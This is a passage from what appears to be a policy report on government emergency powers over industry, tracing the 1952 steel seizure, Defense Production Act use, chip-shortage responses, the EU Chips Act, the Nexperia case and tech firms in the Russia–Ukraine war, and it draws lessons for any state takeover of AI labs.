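Truman's takeover of the steel industry began as a wage dispute. The union's contracts expired at the end of 1951, and the steelworkers kept working while the Wage Stabilization Board studied the case. In March 1952 the board recommended a raise of 26 cents an hour. The companies refused to pay it unless they could charge $12 more per ton, far more than price controls allowed. Wilson thought the raise too generous and resigned. The union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

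A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The order, reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), left most of the business as it was. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to act as operating managers for the United States. Managers went on collecting and spending money in the companies' names, and shareholders could still receive dividends. But Sawyer could set wages and working conditions, and the order required him to return the mills when the arrangement was no longer needed for national defense. Officials who seized an AI data center would probably also have to leave much of the operation in place, because they would need its engineers to keep it running.

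The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, an appeals court suspended his order the same day, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against the government, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. The government admitted it was not relying on a statute. Black also rejected the argument that the commander in chief could take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. He wrote that this was a job for Congress, which in 1947 had voted down a proposal to let presidents seize plants in such disputes.

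Truman had statutes that allowed seizure. Title II of the DPA was still in force, but the government's lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let a president take over a plant that refused or failed to fill a mandatory defense order. Truman had not placed such orders with the steel companies, which were willing to make steel but disputed its price.

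### Justice Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* describes his opinion as the most influential part of the case.

- *Congress has authorized the action.* The president has all of his own power plus whatever Congress can delegate, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
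- *Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.* Jackson called this a "zone of twilight." The result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- *The action goes against the will of Congress.* The president's power is at its lowest, because he can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus those that Congress has over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already passed laws on when and how the government could seize property, and Truman had followed none of them.

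If a president seized an AI lab without relying on a statute, the lab's lawyers would argue that the seizure went against the will of Congress, which gave presidents a requisition power in 1950 and deliberately let it expire. They could also point to any remaining seizure law whose conditions the president had not met. The government would answer that an expired law is not a prohibition and that the case belongs in the zone of twilight. The lab would have the better argument, but a president who waited for Congress to pass a seizure law, or properly used an existing one, would be in the category where Jackson considered presidential power strongest.

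The size of the war could also change the outcome. Jackson was alarmed by the idea that a president could gain power over American industry by sending troops abroad on his own authority. But Harold Burton noted that the country was not facing an imminent invasion or total war, and he left open what a president might do if it were. Tom Clark, who also voted against Truman, believed that presidents have extensive power in a grave emergency when Congress has not set out a procedure. Clark and the three dissenters, four of the nine justices, thus accepted some emergency power without a statute. *Youngstown* therefore protects companies less reliably in a general war than in a limited one.

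The strike that Truman had tried to prevent began soon after the ruling and lasted 53 days. Before the decision, Defense Secretary Robert Lovett had sworn that a stoppage would immediately and seriously reduce weapons production, and that 84 percent of the output of certain alloy steels was going into military goods. Steel stocks fell to dangerous levels by mid-July, and the strike reduced output by roughly 20 million tons of steel and 520,000 cars. But Bell judges the damage less severe than officials had feared. During the strike, officials tightened the Controlled Materials Plan to ration the available steel. The workers settled for 21.5 cents an hour and the companies for a price increase of $5.20 a ton.

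### Why three titles survived

Congress had been trimming the act since 1951. Businesses attacked price controls as "un-American," and that year's renewal loosened the controls and barred the government from building and running defense plants. In 1952 many House members wanted to let the whole act expire. Dwight Eisenhower then campaigned against direct controls and won, and by 1953 defense production was meeting current needs and negotiators were working on a ceasefire. Congress renewed Titles I, III and VII and let the other four lapse. Most of the nineteen agencies closed.

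The titles that lapsed had affected people who could complain loudly. Price and wage controls applied to every shopper, employer and union, and credit controls affected anyone buying a house. The requisition power was used against fewer people, but after the steel case any company could imagine losing its property. The surviving titles burdened the public less and benefited some companies. Title III gave them loans and customers, and voluntary agreements under Title VII gave them antitrust protection.

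Title I survived because the military kept using it. Eisenhower gave missile and satellite programs the highest priority, ahead of other defense work. Bell describes a contractor, Elser, that left the elevators in a veterans' agency building unfinished because it put elevators for missile silos first. The agency sought damages but had to drop the matter, because the act protected companies that had broken other contracts to follow a priority order. The congressional audit agency GAO found that during the shortages of 1973 and early 1974, the worst since the Korean War, defense contractors suffered less than other companies because they had priority ratings. It suggested that Congress consider extending the system to vital civilian programs such as energy.

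Congress widened the act's purpose, adding energy to its definition of national defense in 1980 and emergency preparedness in the 1990s. These additions gave civilian agencies their own reasons to want the law renewed. Allocation on the scale of the Controlled Materials Plan never returned, and The Conference Board, a business research group, describes the allocation power as unused since the Cold War.

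By 2018 Congress had renewed the act more than fifty times, occasionally for only a few days. Most of the act expired on October 20, 1990, and Congress did not restore it until August 17, 1991. The gap covered all of that winter's war against Iraq, though Congress backdated the renewal. Neenan and Nicastro's list of renewals has another gap of almost eight months in 1992.

A lapse does limited damage because contracts and commitments made under the act continue, and four sections have no expiration date. They include the protection for voluntary agreements and the legal immunity for companies that obey DPA orders. Another forbids presidents to impose wage or price controls under the act unless Congress authorizes them first. The August 2018 renewal extended everything else to September 30, 2025.

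## 2020–2025: chip shortages and government orders to chipmakers

The Defense Production Act (DPA) was in force when carmakers began to run out of chips at the end of 2020. The shortage came from the pandemic, not a war, and lasted into 2023 for some products. It is still the best recent evidence of what governments do when an industry they care about can't get chips.

The chip shortage began when car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020 and carmakers canceled their chip orders. People stuck at home were buying laptops and game consoles, so chip factories gave the free capacity to electronics companies. Car sales then recovered faster than the carmakers expected, and they had to wait behind other customers. They had little influence with the factories. Cars brought in only about 3 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2020, and many carmakers had never dealt with TSMC because they bought finished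 parts from suppliers such as Bosch. Those suppliers bought chips from companies such as NXP, which used TSMC for some of its production. A winter storm in Texas in February 2021 and a fire at a Japanese plant in March then took several factories offline.

Paying more did not produce chips quickly. A silicon wafer takes about three months to go through a factory, even when its order is moved to the front of the queue, and a new factory takes two years or more to build and equip. Cars also depend heavily on chips made with older generations of manufacturing technology, called process nodes. The industry labels nodes in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. TSMC was making phone processors at 5 nanometers while many car parts still used chips at 40 or above. Old factories are profitable because their machines were paid off long ago. A new one making chips that sell for a dollar or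 two would have needed years of high demand to recover its cost, and the buyers asking for it had just canceled their orders. Moving a part to a newer chip meant redesigning it and repeating the safety tests.

Japan was one of the faster countries to get a new plant running. TSMC announced a plant in Kumamoto in November 2021, the Japanese government promised up to 476 billion yen, and volume production began at the end of 2024. By then the shortage was over, partly because demand for phones and computers had fallen.

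### Appeals and a questionnaire

Governments first responded to the chip shortage with requests. In January 2021 Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, asking for help in getting car chips, and American, Japanese and EU officials made similar appeals. Wang later asked Germany to help Taiwan get vaccines. TSMC announced that it was speeding up production of car chips and shifting some capacity to them, although its factories were full. It changed which customers it served first at the request of several governments that had no power to order it to.

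In February 2021 President Biden ordered a 100-day review of four supply chains, including the one for chips and advanced packaging. The review, published in June, recommended at least $50 billion for chip manufacturing and research. But officials still could not tell who had the chips. According to the Los Angeles Times (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's team had spent months trying to learn how companies allocated their supply, and many refused to hand over the data. Raimondo also wanted to know whether anyone was hoarding chips.

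On September 23, 2021, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave the industry 45 days to fill in a questionnaire. Answering was voluntary, but she warned that she might invoke the Defense Production Act against companies that did not respond. "I don't want to have to do anything compulsory," she told them (Taipei Times, 2021). In its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security asked chipmakers for their main products' lead times in 2019 and at the time of the request, their inventories, and each product's top three customers with their shares of its sales. Chipmakers normally keep these customer details confidential, even from other customers.

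Raimondo called the chief executives herself. On the day of the deadline she told Bloomberg that every major chipmaker had promised to comply and that she did not expect to need the DPA. TSMC replied but announced that it had left out data on specific customers. Under the threat of the DPA, companies that had refused for months answered within weeks, but without the most sensitive data.

The U.S. Department of Commerce published the results in January 2022. It had received more than 150 responses and found that median demand among buyers was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019, without a matching rise in supply. The department also reported that most factories were running at more than 90 percent of capacity and that carmakers had built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected in 2021. Most alarming, the median chip buyer's inventory had fallen from 40 days of stock in 2019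 to less than five, so a company at that level would have to stop work if one supplier closed for a week.

The government did not use the data to redirect any chips. In the full title of its press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, the U.S. Department of Commerce called on Congress to pass a bill containing $52 billion for the industry. Congress passed a version in August 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidized new American plants. This is some evidence against the AI forecast's step from shortage to government control, because Raimondo had a shortage that idled car factories and a law she was ready to cite in public, and the government still responded with subsidies.

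### Rated orders for ventilators and vaccines

No government is publicly known to have forced a chipmaker to serve one civilian customer ahead of another during the shortage. Unlike carmakers' orders, the Pentagon's ordinary contracts carry priority ratings, so some chipmakers will have moved military orders forward, as they do every year.

The government used the DPA much more readily for medical supplies. In March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to use it to make General Motors build ventilators, which GM had already begun preparing to do with a small manufacturer. This led to a rated contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489 million. In April the Federal Emergency Management Agency went further and made a rare modern use of the allocation power, holding exports of masks, respirators and gloves while it decided whether Americans needed them.

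The government also put ratings on its vaccine contracts. Companies that sold filters or sterile plastic bags for vaccine production had to supply the rated manufacturers first, so other customers had to wait, including makers of other drugs and foreign vaccine producers. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked Biden to let raw materials out of the United States. That June the administration removed the ratings from three vaccines that American regulators had not authorized, so that suppliers could choose which orders to fill first.

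In the medical cases, the government was the customer, so it had a contract it could give a priority rating, and the companies and their suppliers were largely within reach of American law. But the government was not buying the missing cars, and many of the relevant chip factories were in Asia. Even a priority rating on an order at an American factory would have helped one buyer by hurting another, because the production lines were already full and the other buyers included makers of medical devices.

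New AI chips come from Taiwan, which puts them in the same position as car chips. But many data centers that already hold AI chips are in the United States, and the Pentagon has contracts with the labs that use them, so rated orders for computing time could work much as they did for ventilators.

### The EU's crisis stage

The European Union wrote its own emergency powers over chipmakers into the Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023. The powers can be used only after the EU's member governments activate a "crisis stage," which requires two conditions. First, serious disruptions must be causing significant shortages of chips or the materials for making them. Second, those shortages must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products in critical sectors, badly enough to seriously harm those sectors. The critical sectors include energy, transport, banking, health,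 digital infrastructure, food and defense. Car manufacturing is not on the list, so a repeat of the 2021 chip shortage might not qualify.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, must find concrete and reliable evidence that the conditions for a crisis stage are met. It consults a board of national representatives and then proposes activating the stage to the Council, where the member governments decide by qualified majority. A crisis stage can last up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it more than once. The emergency measures stop as soon as the stage ends, so the EU's powers have a much firmer end than the DPA's have had.

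During a crisis stage the Commission has three tools. The first is to demand information from any company in the chip supply chain about its production capacity and disruptions, with fines of up to €300,000 for late, false or incomplete answers. That is a small sum for a large chipmaker, but more than Raimondo could threaten with her voluntary form. The second is to buy chips jointly for two or more governments that ask it to, as the EU did with COVID-19 vaccines.

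The third tool is the priority-rated order, which overrides a company's other contracts and protects it from lawsuits by customers whose contracts it breaks to fill the order. A company that ignores one can face a penalty of up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for each working day. For a company with annual sales of €10 billion, that would be up to about €410,000 a day. The Commission can issue an order only as a last resort and at a fair price, and cannot issue one if the company is technically unable to fill it or if it would cause the company particular hardship.

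Few companies can receive these orders. They apply only to two kinds of plant with special status under the act and to companies that accepted the obligation in return for public money. As of the end of 2025, those plants were not expected to operate before 2028, the Commission had not written the rules for issuing the orders, and the Council had never activated a crisis stage.

Two clauses of the European Chips Act deal with other countries' emergency powers. A company in the EU that receives a foreign government's request for chip data must tell the Commission, which can then ask for the same data. The Commission proposed the act in February 2022, a few months after the American questionnaire, and this clause looks like a response to it. A company must also report a foreign order to put another country's customers first. If that order would significantly affect critical sectors in Europe,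 the Commission can issue a competing one. A chipmaker with plants on both sides of the Atlantic could therefore be legally required to give priority to both American and European customers.

In June 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the act. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) lists insufficient crisis preparedness as one of two problems to fix, and an evaluation of the old law had found that the EU knew too little about its supply chains. According to *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, the trigger would stay almost word for word the same. But the Commission could demand information, backed by fines, as soon as there was an alert, before any vote in the Council. Priority orders could also reach makers of equipment and materials, packaging companies and some chip designers, if they had special status or had accepted the duty in return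 for public money. The proposal still has to pass the Parliament and the Council.

Freshfields concludes that both legal conditions could arguably be met if a geopolitical conflict or an export blockade disrupted the manufacturer that makes about 90 percent of leading-edge chips. A Taiwan crisis could disrupt TSMC in this way. The lack of chips to order would therefore be a bigger obstacle than the legal test. The Commission expects pilot output from the EU's first plant combining leading-edge production with advanced packaging between 2030 and 2033.

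### Nexperia

The Dutch government went further in the autumn of 2025, using a law from the Korean War period. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. It was once part of the electronics company Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2018. The United States had put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, and on September 29, 2025, extended those restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on the list.

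The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which had not been used in its 73 years, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). His order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for one year. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) adds that the minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, while normal production continued. The order fell short of seizure because the minister did not run the company, but it gave him a veto over the owner.

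The Dutch government's official reason for taking control of Nexperia was that serious governance problems could lead to crucial technology leaving Europe. American pressure may have been another reason. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials had warned the Dutch of further measures unless Nexperia removed its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The two explanations fit together fairly well. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang in October at the request of Nexperia's own managers, and later found signs that he had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions without consulting his colleagues.

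China responded on October 4 by stopping exports of Nexperia's finished products, according to Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe and sends them to China for assembly and packaging, so its European factories could keep working, but the finished chips were stuck in China. The Dutch public learned of their government's order only on October 12.

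The shortage affected carmakers within weeks. Honda halted production of some cars, Nissan cut output at two plants, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers. The European Commission could not demand data because no crisis stage was in effect. It set up a small task force of experts from eight countries because coordinating all 27 member states would have taken too long.

Karremans's order, made under a law meant to keep goods available, had set off the worst shortage of those chips in years. China relaxed its block in early November under a deal with Washington, after Trump met Xi Jinping, which eased the shortage. On November 19 Karremans suspended the order, which had been in force for 50 days. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a constructive step after good talks with Beijing.

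The court's measures stayed in place after the suspension, so Jacobs is wrong to describe it as a return of control to Wingtech. The measures kept Zhang suspended and put the voting rights of Wingtech's shares under independent administration, and in February 2026 the court also ordered an investigation that would last months, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026). Meanwhile, relations within the company were breaking down. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that the Chinese unit accused the Dutch headquarters of interrupting its wafer supply, and headquarters accused the Chinese unit of ignoring instructions.

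In September, the state-run China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) reported that a Chinese court had frozen 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker. In November the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, also state-run. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they want a majority or minority stake.

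The emergency power ended within seven weeks, but control of the company has lasted more than a year because it moved to a civil court, which acted under ordinary company law without a declared emergency. Someone looking only for emergency statutes that never expire would miss this kind of lasting control.

### From car chips to AI chips

In each of these episodes, officials lacked information. The American questionnaire took about four months from announcement to published findings, at a time when the typical buyer had less than five days of stock. In the Nexperia case, China took four days to respond, while the EU was still working out which industries were exposed. A government that wanted to allocate AI computing would have an easier start, because the few companies that own most of it already measure its use. But it would still have to ask them, and they would probably treat questions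 about their customers much as TSMC did in its reply to Raimondo.

China's retaliation worked on the Dutch because the two countries were at peace, both wanted trade to resume, and Beijing could offer to lift its block. In a war over Taiwan, Beijing would probably already have cut off much of the trade it could, so fear of provoking it would restrain Western governments much less. That fear would restrain them more in a quarantine, when trade was still moving and both sides could still lose it.

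The pandemic shortage is a poor guide to a chip cutoff because supply never collapsed. Factories were running at almost full capacity, and the dispute was over whose orders to fill first. Governments could appeal to TSMC because it had chips to allocate. If its Taiwanese plants stopped, there would be almost no other supplier of advanced AI chips to turn to, whereas Nexperia's customers could at least look for similar parts from other makers.

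A chip cutoff would also create less immediate political pressure over AI labs than over carmakers. A car plant uses chips in every vehicle, so when deliveries stop, production stops and workers go home, sometimes within days. Their employers then call the economy minister, as Altmaier knew. A cutoff would slow the labs' growth, but their data centers would keep running, so ministers would not face similar shutdowns. If a government quickly took control of AI computing, it would more likely be because the military wanted the existing machines than because the labs could not buy new ones.

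## 2022–2026: technology firms in the Russia–Ukraine war

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, much of the technology that Ukraine needed to keep fighting belonged to foreign companies, most of them American. Ukraine had no legal power over those companies. The US government did, but it was supplying Ukraine rather than fighting in the war itself. Companies therefore donated many services at first, and disputes over who would pay for the services and who could cut them off came later.

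### Cloud storage and cyber defense

A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed a law that had kept government data out of the public cloud, meaning data centers that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run for many customers. On the day of the invasion, an Amazon manager, Liam Maxwell, met Ukraine's ambassador in London, and they listed the records the state most needed to protect, such as the population register and land titles. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, Ukrainian officials copied the records onto them, and Amazon loaded the copies into data centers abroad. By June 2022 it had moved more than 10 million gigabytes from 27 ministries and from universities and companies. Microsoft moved other agencies' data. Russia hit a government data center with a cruise missile early in the war.

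The companies paid for most of this themselves. Microsoft extended its free services through 2023 and valued its total help at more than $400 million. Either company could have stopped hosting the data, but Ukraine could have kept its own copies and looked for another host. The larger risk was therefore that the free services would end.

Ukraine also relied on technology firms for cyber defense. Hours before the invasion, Microsoft found new malware built to wipe Ukrainian government computers, warned Kyiv and updated its antivirus software. Google protected Ukrainian websites for free against attacks that flood them with traffic. The British government hired commercial security firms to protect Ukrainian agencies through a £6.35 million program. If one of these firms had pulled out, its software would probably have kept running for a while, but without updates against new attacks.

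### Satellite images and targeting software

In August 2022 a Ukrainian charity run by the television presenter Serhiy Prytula spent about 600 million hryvnias (roughly $16 million) of public donations to give the army the use of a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE. The satellite could take images at night and through clouds. ICEYE still operated it, so the company could have cut off Ukraine's access.

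Palantir's software combines satellite images, drone video and other reports to help officers choose targets. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, met President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv in June 2022, and in 2023 he claimed that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. The claim is hard to check, and Karp had a commercial interest in making it. Time magazine reported in 2024 that Palantir had provided its tools for free because it was keen to show what they could do. Palantir could have withdrawn them, but it would have lost its best advertisement.

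Ukraine also received American commercial satellite images under a contract that it was not a party to. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid the satellite company Maxar to run an image library and gave allied governments accounts. After Trump and Zelensky quarreled in the Oval Office on February 28, 2025, the administration paused arms deliveries and then intelligence sharing. On March 7 Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended Ukraine's accounts. Four days later, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Washington resumed the aid, and Ukraine soon regained access to the images.

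The US government did not need an emergency law to stop sharing the satellite imagery it had bought from Maxar. Maxar had no decision to make, and its contracts with other customers continued. When a company sells mainly through one government, that government can cut off anyone who gets the product through it.

### Starlink from donation to contract

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, was the hardest service to replace. SpaceX has launched about 11,000 Starlink satellites into low orbit since 2019, according to ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*. On the morning of the invasion, hackers disabled thousands of modems on the satellite network of Viasat, another American company, whose service the Ukrainian military used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked Musk for Starlink,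 and Musk switched it on within hours.

SpaceX donated more than two-thirds of the first 5,000 or so Starlink terminals that the US aid agency USAID delivered, and USAID bought the rest. Poland and other governments paid for many of the later ones. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep funding the service and estimated the cost of the next twelve months at nearly $400 million. After CNN reported this, Musk said that SpaceX would keep paying anyway. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had bought Starlink service for Ukraine but kept the terms secret.

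Between the donation and the contract, Musk made decisions that a government would normally make. He has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage around Sevastopol, in Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet, because he feared complicity in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched coverage off during the attack, then accepted Musk's correction that it had not been on. NDTV's *US Asked Musk For Years To Alter Starlink Service In Ukraine*, a Reuters story, reports that Musk separately ordered staff to cut coverage in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake. This surprised White House officials, who had been pressing SpaceX to expand the service.

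The same story describes a long series of official requests. The Biden administration asked SpaceX to shut off terminals that it believed Hezbollah and the Houthis were using, and SpaceX deactivated at least some of them. Both the Biden and Trump administrations asked for service inside Iran. The former officials who described these requests mentioned contacts between the Pentagon, the White House and SpaceX, sometimes with intelligence attached, but mentioned no use of the DPA. The ladder of control that begins with information demands does not include such requests.

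### The restrictions of 2026

Russia also used Starlink, although US sanctions forbid selling it there. In January 2026 Ukrainian officials were finding terminals on Russian attack drones. The terminals let operators steer the drones in real time and made them hard to jam. Ukraine's government responded with a "whitelist." According to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*, civilians would register their terminals at a public service center and soldiers would register theirs through Delta, the military's digital system, while SpaceX would block unregistered terminals.

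By February 5, SpaceX had blocked unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine, including those used by Russian forces, according to Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine have been 'cut off'*. An adviser to the Ukrainian defense minister claimed that Russian command had collapsed, and one pro-Kremlin blogger admitted that there were no alternatives for now. The block also cut off some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered. Ukraine and SpaceX controlled access by agreement, with Ukraine supplying the list of registered terminals and SpaceX enforcing it against both armies.

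By October, Ukraine's military relied heavily on Starshield, the version of its service that SpaceX sells to governments and runs partly over Starlink's satellites. Financial Express' *Elon Musk defends Starlink restrictions in Ukraine* reports that the military got Starshield through contracts with the US government that were due to run until May 15, 2027. On the night of October 13, terminals stopped working without warning on anything moving faster than 100 miles per hour (161 kilometers per hour). This crippled the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Ukrainian forces called SpaceX customer support to find out what had happened.

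Washington had a plausible motive for slowing Ukraine's Starshield service. Trump wanted Ukraine to stop bombing Russian refineries because fuel prices were hurting his party before the November elections. On October 9 his envoys complained about the strikes to Ukrainian officials in Miami. According to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that Pentagon leaders then received a message from inside the White House to slow the service. A senior US official said the president had made no such request.

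The other accounts conflict. Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that any limits came from the military and ultimately the president. In a letter to Musk, senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) noted that Hegseth had suggested that SpaceX could itself impose restrictions under its terms of service, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had also said the decision lay with SpaceX. According to UNIAN's *Democrats in Congress are threatening to cut off funding for SpaceX*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order. Trump said he had told Musk to "put it back."

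The service returned to its earlier speeds on October 24. That day Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had restricted ordinary Starlink, not Starshield, because Ukraine had broken the rules by using it for offensive drone strikes. He said the commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use." But the published terms, quoted in Silverman's *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (2026), also rule out defensive weapons. Read literally, they would forbid the interceptors Musk seemed to allow. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, replied that commercial terminals in Ukraine already cut out at 70 to 90 kilometers per hour and could not guide long-range strikes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return* (2026).

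On November 12 Zelensky reported that the 100-mph limit was back along the entire front. SpaceX denied making any change, and the Pentagon's inspector general had already declined to investigate the October disruption, according to Bellini's *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*. So a paying government and a contract with six months left did not secure the service. Congress could not find out who had restricted it, whereas a published order under the DPA would at least have shown who signed it.

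Ukraine is looking for substitutes. On October 1 the Ukrainian company HIMERA and its Danish partner GomSpace launched a first test satellite for a network under Ukrainian control, although it went up on a SpaceX rocket (Averre 2026, *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*). HIMERA expects to need at least 100 satellites for continuous coverage, according to Telegraf's *Starshield снова ограничили*. The same article describes HiSky, an Israeli service that cannot carry good live video but that media reports have linked to Ukrainian long-range drones.

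### Ukraine's own drone and software makers

Ukraine had full legal power over its own companies but used it unevenly. In November 2022, under martial law, it seized the shares of five large industrial companies, including the aircraft-engine maker Motor Sich and two oil companies, and put them under the Defense Ministry. It left its drone and software start-ups in private hands and became their main customer.

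Ukraine's government let drone makers earn a profit of up to 25 percent on state contracts, far more than older arms makers could. It also gave grants through Brave1, an agency it set up in 2023. The Defense Ministry reported buying more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024, about 96 percent of them from Ukrainian makers. Under a later scheme, combat units earn points by uploading video of confirmed hits and use them to choose drones from an online market, which the state pays for.

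The companies gave up some freedom in return. For most of the war the government kept them from exporting, even when they could build more than it could afford to buy, and they depended on it to exempt their engineers from the draft. These restrictions amount to a mild form of allocation.

The state also controls battlefield video, which AI developers badly want. Reuters reported that by late 2024 a Ukrainian nonprofit system called OCHI had collected about 2 million hours of it from more than 15,000 drone crews. In January 2026 Brave1 opened a "data room" built on Palantir's software, where approved companies can use data the military has gathered to train models that detect and intercept drones. Fedorov, by then defense minister, said Ukraine would also let allies train their models on its data. Ukraine needs the companies' models, and the companies cannot get such data elsewhere, so neither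 side has much reason to coerce the other.

### Russia: ownership first

The Russian state's hold on large internet companies grew before the invasion. In 2019, while parliament was considering a bill to cap foreign ownership, the search company Yandex gave a new foundation a veto over sales of large stakes and sensitive technology. In December 2021 an insurer and a media company close to the Kremlin took control of VK, the largest Russian social network. VK's new chief executive was Vladimir Kiriyenko, whose father is a senior aide to President Vladimir Putin. VK later built Max, a messaging app that the state has required sellers to install on new phones since September 2025.

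The war broke up Yandex. Its parent company was Dutch and listed on Nasdaq, but most of its business was in Russia. In June 2022 the EU sanctioned Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, who resigned. Yandex sold its news service and blogging platform, the parts most exposed to censorship, to VK that year. In February 2024 the parent agreed to sell all its Russian businesses for 475 billion rubles, about $5.2 billion. Russian rules required owners from "unfriendly" countries to sell for at most half the market value. The buyers were Yandex managers and Russian investors, including a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil. The sale closed in July 2024.

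Yandex's Dutch parent kept a few foreign start-ups and a data center in Finland. It renamed itself Nebius and now rents out AI chips. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion. Russia got the search engine, the data on its citizens and most of the staff, but lost the part of the company best placed to raise money for AI. The state decided who could sell, to whom and at what discount, so it did not need to seize anything.

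The Russian government mostly tried to stop programmers from leaving. A week after the invasion, Putin ordered tax breaks for IT companies and draft deferments for young IT workers. When he called up 300,000 reservists that September, employees of approved IT companies could claim exemption. Even so, the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, estimated in December that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left and not come back.

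Russian factories had less choice. A July 2022 law barred companies from refusing state contracts for military operations abroad and let the government impose overtime, powers that go further than an American rated order. That September, parliament added prison terms for managers who failed to fill defense orders. Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, already owned much of the electronics industry, so the government did not need to take it over. At Alabuga, a state-backed industrial zone in Tatarstan, teenagers from a vocational college helped assemble attack drones.

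The war explains only part of the difference in ownership between Russia and the West. The Kremlin already wanted control of what Russians read online, and the invasion removed the foreign shareholders who stood in the way. Ukraine also seized companies, but they were heavy industrial ones with fixed plants. Governments at war tend to treat software companies more gently, perhaps because software workers can leave, as 100,000 Russians did. An AI lab resembles both kinds of company, because its engineers can leave but its data center is fixed in place.

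### If the United States were fighting

The American government could tolerate a company's refusal in Ukraine because its own soldiers did not depend on the company's cooperation. In October 2001, when American forces were fighting in Afghanistan, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite, for about $1.9 million a month. The government could have restricted the images under the satellite's license, but it chose to pay for them. In the 2026 war with Iran, officials also asked SpaceX for help with service inside the country.

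Both were wars against much weaker enemies, in which the military could buy all the satellite capacity it wanted. A war with China would put those satellites at risk and leave the armed forces competing with civilian customers for the remaining capacity, so a request might no longer be enough. To address this, the Space Force has begun to write contracts with satellite companies similar to those under which airlines, since 1952, have promised planes for emergencies in exchange for peacetime government business.

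Like Ukraine, Taiwan would depend on services that Washington or an American owner could restrict. It has looked for alternatives to Starlink, partly because SpaceX would not accept Taiwan's rules on local ownership, and Musk's car company, Tesla, has one of its largest factories in Shanghai.

A lab that runs a model in its own data centers can change or limit the service at any time, much as SpaceX can. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was about such a limit. After the Starshield slowdown, Representative James Himes, the incoming chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote that his committee could not fund systems "that the government will not fully control," as The Kyiv Independent's *Incoming Democratic chairman warns US lawmakers could halt SpaceX funding* (2026) reports. He was threatening to withhold money, not to take over SpaceX. An equivalent demand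 on an AI lab would probably be for a copy of the model on government machines, and would come well before anyone proposed taking over the lab.

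## 2023–2026: emergency powers aimed at AI companies

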